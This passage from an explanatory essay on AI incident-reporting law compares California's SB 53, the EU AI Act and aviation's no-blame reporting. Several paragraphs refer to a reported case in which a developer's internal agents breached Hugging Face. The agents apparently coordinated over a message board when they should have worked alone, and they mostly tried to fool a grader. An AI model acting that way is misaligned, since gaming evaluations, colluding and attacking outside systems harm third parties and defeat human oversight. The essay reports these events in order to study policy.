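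OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. It presented these agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they do not get the employee-level access Altman promised.

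Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But staff who believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous will tell them less, as the crews at Malmstrom did with visiting inspectors.

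### What the law requires

By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. China's rule of 2023 is mostly about illegal content. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are closer to the reporting of accidents:

| | California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | The EU's AI Act and its code of practice |
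|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Deaths, serious harm to people, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| How fast | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
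| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Near-misses | Only deception that gets around the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | No general duty to report them |
| Publication | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |
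| Protection for staff | Employees whose work concerns these risks | The EU's general rules on whistleblowers |

The code of practice is voluntary, but it sets out how a company can meet its duty under Article 55 of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. The White House accord is not legally binding, and its pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators does not require companies to report incidents.

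The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which allows five days for a first report. OpenAI announced the attack a day after connecting it to its own agents, so the deadline would have changed little. However, a company could argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover an internal prototype that was never on the market. California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. Because nobody was killed or injured, OpenAI's duty to report there would depend on whether the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Either side of that question could cite the finding that the agents were mostly trying to fool a grader.

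The biggest weakness of the laws is that neither set of rules would clearly have required a report in May or June, when OpenAI's staff saw the message board and could still have stopped the attack. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

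State attorneys general can already fill some of the gap because, unlike METR, they can investigate without an invitation. CyberScoop reports that 15 of them wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants a law that makes companies publish the records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

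Vague reporting rules tend to fail. When American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies did not report cases in which the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that exempted "testing" could leave incidents unreported in a similar way, since a company decides what it calls a test.

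A company can meet a reporting deadline before it is certain what happened. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report that the company can correct later, which the EU's rules already allow. Under a five-day rule, OpenAI would have first notified Australia about the Medicare intrusion by 17 August instead of on 10 September.

### Reporting without punishment

Mandatory reporting is best suited to serious harm that others might discover anyway. For near-misses, reformers usually point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the NASA programme whose candid reports impressed Perrow. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. With certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or about 40,000 a year,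 roughly ten times the early rate.

Wei and Heim attribute the success of the US aviation incident reporting system partly to its being run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry from the start. The same model does not automatically work in other industries. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

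The FAA can reassure pilots who report incidents by promising not to take away their licences, but AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employers. A regulator's promise would therefore do little unless the law also stopped companies from punishing people who report. Removing names from reports would protect engineers better than companies, because there are only a few frontier developers and anyone in the field could guess which of them had run 1,200 agents on a cybersecurity test.

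The scheme would also need a body that neither regulates nor competes with the developers and has the expertise to understand the reports. Wei and Heim doubt that competing companies would join willingly, because these companies have been reluctant to share even basic technical information. Another of aviation's voluntary programmes relies on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. A close partnership between the government and a few powerful developers could make the government less willing to confront them.

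Companies' strongest objection is liability. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Without such protection, a company may write less down and so learn less from its own incidents. But if everything in a report became secret, victims such as Hugging Face could lose evidence they needed. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but leave the original records open to the courts.

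Trade secrets are a weaker objection. OpenAI removed details such as the agents' budgets and how it had trained the internal model, but the reviewers could still explain what had happened. Anthropic justifies embedded evaluators in the same way, since they can see commercial secrets but publish only their evidence and conclusions. The remaining problem is that the company decides what counts as a secret. The law could give that decision to whoever receives the report.

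Security is a real concern because a detailed report of a software flaw can help attackers before anyone fixes it. OpenAI handled this well by privately telling the maker of the compromised software about the flaw on 6 July. But OpenAI had no obvious place to report the broader lesson, that agents had learned to communicate when they should have been working alone, and its own response leaders had missed the lesson's importance. Other companies could have acted on this lesson without the technical details. Anthropic searched its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a warning on 6 July might have prompted that search more than two weeks earlier.
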